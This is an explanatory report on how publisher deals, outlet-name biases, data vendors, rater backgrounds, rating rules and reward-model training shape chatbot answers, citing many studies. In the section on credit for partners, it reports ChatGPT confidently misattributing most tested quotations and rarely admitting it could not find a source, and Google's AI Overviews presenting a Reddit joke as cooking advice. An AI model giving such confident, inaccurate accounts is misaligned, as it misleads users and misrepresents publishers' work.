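RESONEO's findings suggest that if OpenAI's ranking favours partners, free users should see more partner results than paying users do. For most questions in the free version, nearly all results came from OpenAI's own index. In the paid version's reasoning mode, about three quarters came from Google, so OpenAI had less control over the order. RESONEO did not test whether free users see more partner results.

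OtterlyAI and the two German studies used quite different methods and reached similar results, so partners probably have some advantage on ChatGPT. It is not known how much of that advantage comes from payment. Much of it could come from access to their content and from OpenAI's choice of popular partners, even if OpenAI did not keep the promise in its leaked deck.

### Do models trust some outlets' names more than others?

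A model's preference for certain sources can affect which search results it chooses to use. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences in twelve models from companies including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

In the basic experiment, researchers gave a model two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and asked it to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. They varied the order of the stories and repeated the test for many pairs of outlets. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time. Several models chose some outlets far more often than others, and the larger models generally had stronger preferences.

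When the researchers ran the same test with academic journals and online shops, the models often used the names sensibly. They chose papers labelled with the New England Journal of Medicine 96 per cent of the time on health, but only 19 per cent of the time on computer vision. Preferences among news outlets depended less on the subject, perhaps because most newspapers cover a wide range of subjects.

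When asked directly which outlets they prefer, models sometimes gave rankings that differed a good deal from those implied by their choices between stories. An auditor who relied on a questionnaire could therefore get the wrong answer about how a chatbot treats a partner.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, an American news aggregator that groups coverage of the same event from outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right. For each of 3,855 events, a model received one article of each kind and had to choose one. The researchers sometimes hid the outlets' names, sometimes showed them and sometimes swapped them, so that an article from a right-leaning outlet might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

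Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the models' choices. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and articles from right-leaning outlets did better when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. The preference was therefore partly for the outlet's name rather than the views in the article. This may partly explain the results of studies such as Yang's, which found that news citations leaned left at all three companies.

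Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Models did follow positive instructions in a separate test with Amazon sellers, so it seems easier to tell a model what to look for than to make it disregard a name. When asked for the lowest price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70 per cent of the time, up from 48.4 per cent.

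The researchers did not find the cause of these preferences. One simple theory is that a model learns to favour an outlet because its name often appears near praise for its journalism. To test this, they searched ten large training collections for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in more of these documents than CNN or the BBC, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. But the counts do not separate praise from criticism, so an outlet's reputation in the training text could still be the cause.

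Licensing deals are unlikely to be the main cause of chatbots' preferences among outlets. Where models had strong preferences, they tended to rank outlets similarly, even when different companies had made them. If deals produced the preferences, each company's models should favour that company's own partners, so the rankings should differ more. The BBC also ranked high, even though it has tried to stop AI companies from using its work. Khan and colleagues suggest that the rankings are similar because all the companies train on the same web text.

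A licensing deal might still add a smaller preference for partners to the one that models share. The experiments were not designed to detect this, because they did not compare partners with other outlets. The same method could be used to detect it, by holding the content of the articles fixed and checking whether OpenAI's models rank OpenAI's partners higher than other companies' models do.

Such a preference could plausibly arise in post-training. Two of the models Khan and colleagues tested began as the same Llama model from Meta, but had different post-training and ended up with markedly different preferences. OpenAI has said it uses post-training to make answers about publishers' content more accurate. If the training examples repeatedly reward the model for citing partners, it might learn to prefer their names in general. This is conjecture, since OpenAI has not published those examples.

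All twelve models were small, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Larger models generally showed stronger preferences in the tests, so there is no reason to assume that newer models have lost them. Chen and Koudas found related effects in 2026 with the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Changing only the brand names altered how the models ranked products with identical facts, and ChatGPT added the names of familiar brands to its search queries. If it does the same with newspapers, a familiar outlet could gain an advantage before the search begins.

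An outlet's name may matter more in a real chatbot than in these experiments, because the model often has little other information. RESONEO found that ChatGPT usually works from a page's title, about 200 characters of text and the page's address, which contains the outlet's name. It opens the page itself in only about one case in 80.

Preferring certain names can be reasonable, because an outlet's record is useful evidence when two reports conflict, and human readers rely on it too. But a model that goes by how a name looks may miss the real organisation and trust an impostor who imitates it. In one test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time when it saw the full name, but 53 per cent when it saw the account's real handle on X.

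### Partners do not always get the credit

Even a publisher that ChatGPT favours may not get credit for its work. *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (Tow Center, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT could identify the sources of 200 quotations, ten from each of 20 publishers. The publishers included OpenAI partners, companies suing OpenAI and others with no connection to it. ChatGPT was partly or entirely wrong about 153 of the quotations, and only seven of its responses indicated that it could not find the answer.

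A deal did not protect a publisher from ChatGPT's errors. The New York Post and The Atlantic were OpenAI partners and allowed all of its crawlers, yet ChatGPT often gave wrong information about their articles. One error benefited a partner, when ChatGPT credited Time with a reader's letter to the Orlando Sentinel, whose owner was suing OpenAI. ChatGPT also attributed a New York Times investigation to a website that had copied the whole article. The Times had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but the copy was still available.

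OpenAI objected that this was "an atypical test of our product" and that the Tow Center had withheld its data before publication. People do not normally paste in a quotation and ask where it came from, so most users probably encounter errors less often than the test found. The results are also two years old, though OpenAI still warns on its help page that citations can be incorrect.

More recent evidence shows that chatbots often leave out the source's name. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested models from four companies on 140 articles from Canadian news outlets, with web search switched on. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52 per cent of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28 per cent of the time. The naming rate ranged from 2 per cent for Gemini to 54 per cent for ChatGPT. When the researchers explicitly asked for sources, it rose to between 74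 per cent for Grok and 97 per cent for Claude. The models could usually name the source when asked, so the companies could make this the default.

These errors also weaken the citation studies. If a chatbot credits a partner with another outlet's work, or links to a copy instead of the original, a count of links will misrepresent whose reporting shaped the answer.

### Forum jokes as advice

Retrieval can also bring in text that nobody meant as information. In May 2024, three months after Google signed its deal with Reddit, AI Overviews showed a user advice to mix glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from a joke someone posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier. Reddit readers could recognise the joke from its setting and the replies, but the summary presented it as a cooking tip.

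The licensing deal may be unrelated to this mistake, because Google's search engine had indexed Reddit for years and could have found the post without a contract. Google responded by limiting its use of posts from forums and similar sites in answers where they might mislead people.

Google's products still rely heavily on Reddit for some subjects. In Chen and Koudas's data on home internet services in the United States, Reddit received 13 per cent of Gemini's citations between June and September 2026. Many of those posts probably contain useful experience that no newspaper would print, such as which provider's connection fails every evening. But a chatbot may present one anonymous customer's complaint in the same confident tone it uses for a review based on testing.

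## Who supplies preference data, and whose values does it carry?

A small difference between two data vendors' raters can become a larger difference between the models trained on their ratings. But it is hard to tell how much the choice of vendor matters, because the customer usually decides which answers raters see and which rules they follow.

### The vendors

Mercor, a San Francisco company that began as a recruitment tool, now pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to assess models' answers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays this figure from The Information and adds that about 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A vendor with so few large customers has little reason to resist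 their instructions. In November 2026 Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, 2026).

Surge AI was making $1 billion a year in 2024, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025). Its customers include Google and OpenAI. It finds workers through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and says many of them have advanced degrees. Handshake AI, a competitor, draws on its university contacts and employs about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). Turing started by matching companies with remote programmers. New vendors can grow quickly. AfterQuery's reported valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

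Prolific instead gives researchers access to a pool of participants, whom they can select by characteristics such as country, age or politics. The researchers design the task themselves. Much of the public evidence about who raters are comes from people recruited this way, who may differ from the specialists Mercor recruits.

American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with these vendors. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants more Chinese customers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Some rival American and Chinese models may therefore have learned from the same vendors' raters.

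### What happened after Meta bought into Scale

Scale AI was one of the largest vendors when Meta bought 49 per cent of it for about $14 billion in June 2025. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. A vendor can see what its customers are trying to teach their models, so Meta's rivals had reason to worry. In *Surge gains from independence and quality*, Sacra names Google and OpenAI among the companies with this concern, and thinks Surge won business as a result.

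Within weeks, Scale's customers had another reason to worry. Business Insider found that Scale had left confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit (Ticong, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, 2025).

These concerns were about secrecy and independence. There is no public evidence that Meta used its stake to influence what Scale's raters taught other companies' models. Meta also continued to buy from other suppliers. It was a customer of Mercor until it suspended their work together over a security breach in March 2026, and that work had not resumed by July.

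### From comparisons to rubrics

Vendors now sell more than comparisons of two answers. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes demand moving from labels towards tasks, simulated environments and verifiers, which are programs or procedures that check whether a model has succeeded. Surge's experts write verifiers and rubrics, according to Contrary Research, and by September 2025 the company had a team dedicated to building environments.

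A rubric is a scoring guide. For a question about headaches, a doctor might write one that awards points for asking about other medicines and deducts them for missing a warning sign. An automated grader, often another language model, can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers. The doctor affects every one of those scores, whereas a rater who compares two answers affects a single record. Rubrics therefore give fewer people more influence, though they also put some of the values in writing, where an auditor could read them.

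Much of the work that data vendors sell teaches models skills. A verifier that checks whether a program runs has little to do with a model's politics or manners, so a vendor's revenue is a poor guide to its influence on values. The grader's values matter more when a rubric requires judging whether an answer is respectful or balanced, because the grader has to interpret those words.

Developers might tell a grader to judge as a member of a particular group in order to get a range of views. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that, in models with post-training, such instructions improved judgements for majority groups and worsened them for minority groups. The harm was clearest in judgements of offensiveness, and greatest when the model had to judge as a Black woman. At least for offensiveness, a grader with an assumed identity is a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

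### How ratings become behaviour

Suppose a user asks how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for her work. Answer A advises her to confront the colleague, and answer B advises her to avoid conflict. Neither is wrong, so the choice between them depends partly on values.

Developers commonly fit a reward model's scores, written r, with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for turning comparisons into a ranking:

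chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap that fits their choices is 1.39.

When developers train the assistant on these scores, they penalise it for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the ideal strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the general formula for the model that results. With two possible answers, it becomes

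new odds of A = original odds of A × exp((r_A − r_B) ÷ penalty weight).

Suppose 80 per cent of vendor X's raters prefer A, but 40 per cent of vendor Y's do. The original model gives the two answers equally often, and the penalty weight is 0.5. The table shows the effect of changing the share of ratings the developer buys from each vendor.

| Source of the ratings | Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Trained model gives A |
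|---|---|---|---|
| All from Y | 40% | −0.41 | 31% |
| Half from each | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
| Nine-tenths from X | 76% | 1.15 | 91% |
| All from X | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |

With an even mix of suppliers, raters prefer A by odds of 1.5 to 1. A penalty weight of 0.5 squares those odds to 2.25 to 1, so the model chooses A 69 per cent of the time. When X supplies nine-tenths of the ratings, the same calculation gives odds of about 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. Changing only the mix of suppliers therefore makes the model advise confrontation 22 percentage points more often.

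The penalty weight determines how much the model exaggerates the majority view. At a weight of 1, this model would give A exactly as often as raters prefer it. It would give the majority's answer more often than that at lower weights and less often at higher ones.

The result also depends on the original model. If it had given A only 10 per cent of the time, the same two mixes of ratings would have raised that to 20 and 53 per cent. In practice, a reward model must score millions of possible answers with one set of weights, so it cannot fit every pair exactly. Developers may also stop training before the language model reaches the theoretical result. The example shows how a change of vendor could alter behaviour, but not how large the change would be in a commercial model.

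It also does not explain why the two vendors' ratings differ. The vendors may have recruited people with different values or received different instructions. The developer may also have combined conflicting ratings differently for each vendor.

### Who the raters are

The idea that models take on their raters' politics comes in large part from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, then compared the answers with those of 60 groups in the US population. They scored how closely each model matched each group, with 1 meaning that the model spread its answers over the options exactly as the group did.

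OpenAI's davinci, which had only been through pretraining, matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well, scoring 0.772 and 0.768. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, matched both groups less well, but was closer to very liberal Americans (0.711) than to very conservative ones (0.661). OpenAI's models with human feedback were also closer to richer and better-educated people than to others.

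This roughly fits the demographics OpenAI published in 2022 for the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters were mostly young, college-educated, and White or Southeast Asian, and almost none were 65 or older. People over 65 were among the groups whose opinions the models matched least well.

The resemblance does not prove that the raters caused the shift. Santurkar and colleagues note that the raters and data behind OpenAI's commercial models were secret, so they could not compare the raters' views with the models' answers directly. AI21's model with human feedback behaved much like its pretrained ones, and text-davinci-003 gave answers closer to conservatives' views on religion. The answers from text-davinci-003 were also far more uniform than any group's. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, which no realistic sample of young graduates would do. A training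 process that exaggerates majorities, as in the worked example, could produce this uniformity, though Santurkar and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Later researchers collected ratings from people whose backgrounds they knew. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, and had them talk to 21 models about subjects of their choice. The participants rated the answers without guidelines on what made an answer good.

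Rankings of the models varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. Meta's Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, rankings also differed noticeably between random groups of 100 people, so some of the regional variation may be chance. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards educated, White and Western people.

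Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They took the model that each sample of Americans rated highest and checked how well it suited others. Models that men chose tended to suit the rest of the population less well. Compared with models chosen by a representative sample, those chosen by samples of 100 white people suited the population as a whole slightly better, but suited people who were not white less well. A vendor's customer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss the worse result for people who were not white.

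These rankings show that people prefer different models, but not that training on their ratings would produce different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, again through Prolific, to rate answers to prompts related to gender, then fine-tuned copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

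Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made answers about 3.5 points less toxic. These effects were modest and did not carry over to other qualities. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time.

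Conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals had, yet the conservatives' ratings produced less emotionally aware models. Perhaps raters who score most answers highly give the model less information about how to improve. If so, an auditor could not predict a vendor's effect from its raters' average scores alone.

Raters' backgrounds hardly matter on some questions. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better action in everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each one. The recorded demographic groups favoured the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates. A vendor could probably change its workforce considerably without affecting answers of this kind, but doing so would be riskier for questions about gender or offensive language.

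Raters' working conditions may affect preference data, as may their backgrounds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's judgments change as conditions change during a session, and that the reward model then learns the distortion. If so, two vendors with similar workers but different deadlines could supply different preferences. The paper proposes a way to audit for this effect, which remains a hypothesis.

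### Raters can only choose from what they see

A diverse group of raters has little influence if all the answers they choose from express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grieving user, who might want either a reply that draws on their faith or a secular one. If the model's candidate answers are all secular, a religious rater can only pick the least bad of them, and the data won't show that she wanted a religious answer.

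Researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or self-expression versus economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country, so where a vendor's raters live is a fairly poor guide to what they value.

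The models' answers varied far less than people's preferences. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, which covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Only 15 per cent of sets of four candidate answers, about as many as raters usually see, included one with traditional values.

Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60 per cent. Standard training methods then became much better at learning preferences they had previously missed. The customer normally generates the candidate answers, so changing one prompt can widen the range of values in its data more than hiring a second vendor whose raters see the same four answers.

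### What the instructions say

Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave raters no guidelines, but commercial raters usually work from a rulebook. Several of these rulebooks have become public by accident. The magazine Inc. found an 83-page safety guide, last updated in July 2024, that Surge had left open online. Under its rules, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda, but may tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. It should refuse to explain how to break into an office building, but may describe in general terms how burglars do so.

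Some of the rules determined the rating regardless of what the rater thought. Chatbots were never to give medical advice, and raters had to prefer a standard suggestion to see a professional. A doctor and a student who both followed that rule would produce the same data. Other rules left more to the rater's judgment. Surge told workers that most of its changes let chatbots do more than before, and that anyone who marked an answer unsafe but personally thought it was fine had probably misread the rules. Raters' own views thus became a check on how they read the rules, but only when those views were more permissive.

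The guide also required workers to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that this reflected a "techno-solutionist" outlook. A more charitable reading is that the guide dealt with dangerous content, and that talking about an AI takeover is not dangerous in the way that instructions for making a gun are.

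Surge said the document was "several years old", although it had been updated only a year before Inc. found it. Surge also said it was "purely for our internal research". If so, the rules may never have affected a customer's model. The guide is good evidence of the kind of decision raters face, but it does not show which values reached any particular chatbot.

The instructions for xAI's raters, whom the company calls tutors, were more openly political. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* cites a 2025 Business Insider report that xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. Tutors would have to decide which debates those were, so even detailed instructions left room for their own politics.

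Outsiders cannot judge from Grok's behaviour how well these instructions to tutors worked. xAI also gave the finished chatbot standing instructions, including one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and it trains Grok on posts from X. Either could push Grok's answers in the same direction as the tutors did.

Rulebooks can also affect a model's choice of sources. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, a spreadsheet that Surge made for work on Anthropic's Claude listed websites for raters to use and others to avoid. If raters consistently rewarded answers based on the approved sites, the model might learn to favour those sites even without a licensing deal. Nobody has tested whether the list had this effect.

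The customer's standards can be detailed. Meta's ran to more than 200 pages and set out which behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training its chatbots, according to a Reuters report quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI publishes many of its rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company trains its models to follow the document's principles, that the public version may omit some details, and that the models do not yet fully comply.

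Customers also check that raters follow the rules. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an academic project on training safer models, used a local data company instead of the large platforms Amazon MTurk and Upwork, to allow face-to-face meetings and closer oversight. The company's quality control staff reviewed each batch of work, and the researchers helped with the checks. Raters at first struggled to judge helpfulness separately from harmlessness, so the researchers wrote guides that explained the difference. Such checks make data more consistent and also replace some of the raters' own views with the customer's.

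In the worked example, a rule that raters should favour frank advice would move both X's 80 per cent and Y's 40 per cent towards 100. The choice of vendor would then matter mainly where the rules are vague or don't cover the case. But as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, outsiders can rarely see how closely a commercial model matches the instructions its raters received.

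### What happens when raters disagree

Raters often disagree even when they follow the same rules. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a public dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and found that their preferences diverged in about 39 per cent of the pairs. Among the participants Ali and colleagues recruited, at least two gave the same answer different scores in 85 per cent of cases. The scale had five points, so many of those disagreements may have been small.

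The usual method pools all the comparisons and discards the record of who made them. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the reward model then fits an average rater who may not correspond to any real person. In the worked example, the formula treats a pool that is 60 per cent in favour of A the same way whether it comes from mildly undecided people or from two camps with firm and opposite views.

Majority voting makes the model favour the more popular answer even more. Suppose the developer buys an even mix of ratings, asks five people about each pair and keeps only the winner. Individual raters still prefer A 60 per cent of the time, but A wins 68 per cent of the votes. With the same penalty weight as before, the trained model gives A 82 per cent of the time instead of 69, even though the raters and rules haven't changed.

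Ali and colleagues found that the way disagreement between raters was handled had larger effects than the raters' identity. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes and 0.039 for training only on cases in which all raters agreed. The difference of 0.084 between the first two is more than twice the effect of swapping men's ratings for women's.

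Keeping every individual rating may work better partly because it provides about three times as many training examples as one verdict per answer. Quantity cannot explain everything, though, because averaging the ratings also leaves one verdict per answer and worked almost as well, with a reduction of 0.229. An average preserves some information about how strongly people disagreed, which a majority vote discards. The poor result for unanimous cases is less informative because very few examples were left to train on.

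Quality control raises a similar problem. Vendors and developers commonly remove raters whose answers are erratic, assuming that this only reduces noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

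Inconsistent raters therefore leaned in a particular direction. Some may have been careless, in which case the filter improved the data. Others may have had no settled opinion and made one up because the task required it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out which ratings reflect real preferences before they decide how to combine them. A vendor that scores its workers for reliability, as Surge does according to Sacra, makes part of that decision for its customers.

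### Values the reward model already has

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already picked up associations from its pretraining text. Christian and colleagues found that these associations can survive training on human preferences.

Researchers studied ten widely used reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word in its vocabulary. Models based on Llama tended to prefer words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma preferred words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data.

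The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way, so the pattern did not begin with the raters. To see how much preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early on and then stopped closing. They needed roughly 100,000 to remove most of it.

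Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the others even after training on 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap, perhaps because that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained had only 2 to 3 billion weights. However, the difference between the Llama and Gemma families did not shrink in larger versions and, if anything, grew.

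A vendor that supplies a few thousand comparisons may therefore have less influence than the choice of starting model. In the worked example, the original model affects the result twice, because it sets the assistant's starting odds and influences the scores that change them. Publishers and forums could in principle affect a model's values in the same way, if their text shapes the pretrained model that later becomes a judge. Christian and colleagues did not trace the differences to particular texts, so this is conjecture. Their results also fit *Value Drifts*, which found that ordinary preference data did little to change values a model had learned earlier.

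### Has anyone compared two vendors?

No published study seems to have given two commercial vendors the same prompts, candidate answers and instructions, and then compared the models trained on their ratings. Shen, Sharma and Qin wrote in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) that nobody was yet measuring and comparing preference datasets. They proposed measuring a dataset's size, the number of wrong labels and how much information the comparisons contain. These measures would help a buyer judge quality, but they don't show whose values the data carries.

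Christian and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preferences that did not overlap. Switching collections had little effect on the gap between Llama and Gemma, but adding more data did change it. This suggests that the quantity of ratings may matter more than their source, at least for the values they measured. But each collection combined many kinds of material, so neither resembles what a single vendor would supply.

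AI companies run comparisons privately. According to Huxiu, Chinese buyers test suppliers one at a time by training with and without each one's data, and permanently drop those whose data does not help. The tests are reportedly run to check whether the data improves performance, but they could also reveal changes in values if the buyers measured them. The companies have not published the results.

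Even a well-designed comparison might not identify the people behind the ratings. Huxiu describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item. The first 5 per cent of the delivery was careful work, and the rest was padding. In a case like that, the buyer can learn very little from the vendor's name on the contract about who made the judgements, or whether anyone made them carefully.

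## Do books, forums and paid raters change how a model writes?

A supplier's influence should be easiest to see in a model's style, because anyone can count words and punctuation marks. Experiments have shown that training on one author's books can make a model write like that author, and that people slightly prefer text containing the words chatbots overuse. Usernames in the vocabulary of early GPT models show that OpenAI used text from Reddit. The evidence that Nigerian raters made one model more formal is only correlational, as is most of the evidence linking chatbots' use of lists to raters' preferences. The popular theories that chatbots got "delve" from African English and dashes from old books are still guesses.

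### One author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well chatbots imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes for passages of up to 450 words in an author's style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work. Readers then chose between a human passage and a machine one without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people.

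The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 of the authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the excerpt. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
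|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the machine's passage divided by the odds of choosing the human's, so a split of 74 to 26 becomes a ratio of about 8. The percentages in the column for prompted models are calculated from the published ratios.

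Fine-tuning also removed the usual signs of machine writing. The detection program Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted models' passages as machine-written, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned models' and none of the human ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about a sixth of the experts' dislike of detectable text, and afterwards for almost none. The researchers checked that the models had not simply copied sentences from the books.

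The first round used three models and 50 authors and the second used one model and 30 authors, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among experts. When the writers learned that they had preferred the machine's work, many began to argue that the value of writing lies in the process and not the result.

This is strong evidence that books can change a model's style, but the books made up a far larger share of the training data than licensed books would in pretraining. Every fine-tuning example came from one author, no later training diluted the effect, and the prompt named the author. The median fine-tuning cost was about $80, which covers roughly 3 million tokens at $25 per million. In a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens, that would be one token in every 5 million. A publisher's whole catalogue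 is much bigger, but it mixes the styles of hundreds of authors.

The prompted models suggest that books in pretraining do little to affect how a model writes. Their makers had very probably trained them on many novels, and the prompt supplied 20 excerpts to imitate, yet the experts usually preferred the human passages. Post-training may have replaced whatever range of styles the models had learned with a standard chatbot voice.

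How much an author had written made no clear difference to how well fine-tuned models could imitate them. A contract that let a company fine-tune on a single author's books could therefore matter a great deal to that author, even if the books would be negligible in pretraining.

### Reddit usernames in the vocabulary

Before training a model, a developer builds its list of tokens by searching sample text for frequent strings of characters. Common words get their own token, and rare words consist of several. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found some very odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", among the 50,257 tokens of GPT-J, an open model that uses the same vocabulary as OpenAI's GPT-2.

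*SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced several of these strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were users there. Willison writes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the token "davidjl" probably comes from another user, davidjl123, who posted 163,477 times. When people asked GPT-4 to repeat "davidjl", it wrote "jndl" or "JDL" instead.

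Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that such failures occur when a string is in the vocabulary but missing or nearly missing from the model's training text. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* counts zero occurrences of both SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan in an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, which fits this explanation. *Glitch Token Catalog* found that the rarest tokens in that reconstruction overlapped heavily with those known to cause trouble.

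The usernames prove that the sample OpenAI used to build the vocabulary included Reddit threads. They don't show how much Reddit text the models trained on, and the failures happened because the models had seen so little of these particular threads. They also don't show whether Reddit affected the models' writing style, since a thread of consecutive numbers has no tone to copy. OpenAI built this vocabulary years before it signed a contract with Reddit, so the usernames came from scraped text rather than purchased data.

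### Does a forum's manner reach the answers?

Like its posts, a forum's votes could affect a model's style if a developer used them as preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets, including one based on votes for Reddit comments. They used a program to find how paired answers differed, then estimated how each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. In the Reddit data, informal language or slang raised that chance by 7 percentage points, and a joke in place of advice raised it by 3. Informality and jokes lowered it in an early Anthropic dataset and in PRISM, the ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected.

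A reward model trained only on Reddit votes would therefore probably favour funnier and more casual answers than one trained on PRISM. This is an inference from the votes, because the comparison did not include assistants trained on each dataset.

When a chatbot answers from retrieved Reddit posts, it drops most of their style. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compared Reddit comments with the responses that Reddit Answers, the platform's own AI search tool, built from them. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 per cent of the comments but 0.06 per cent of the responses. Swearing and expressions of certainty were also rarer in the responses. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini removed the first person in a similar way when given the same queries, so the cause is probably how assistants summarise in general.

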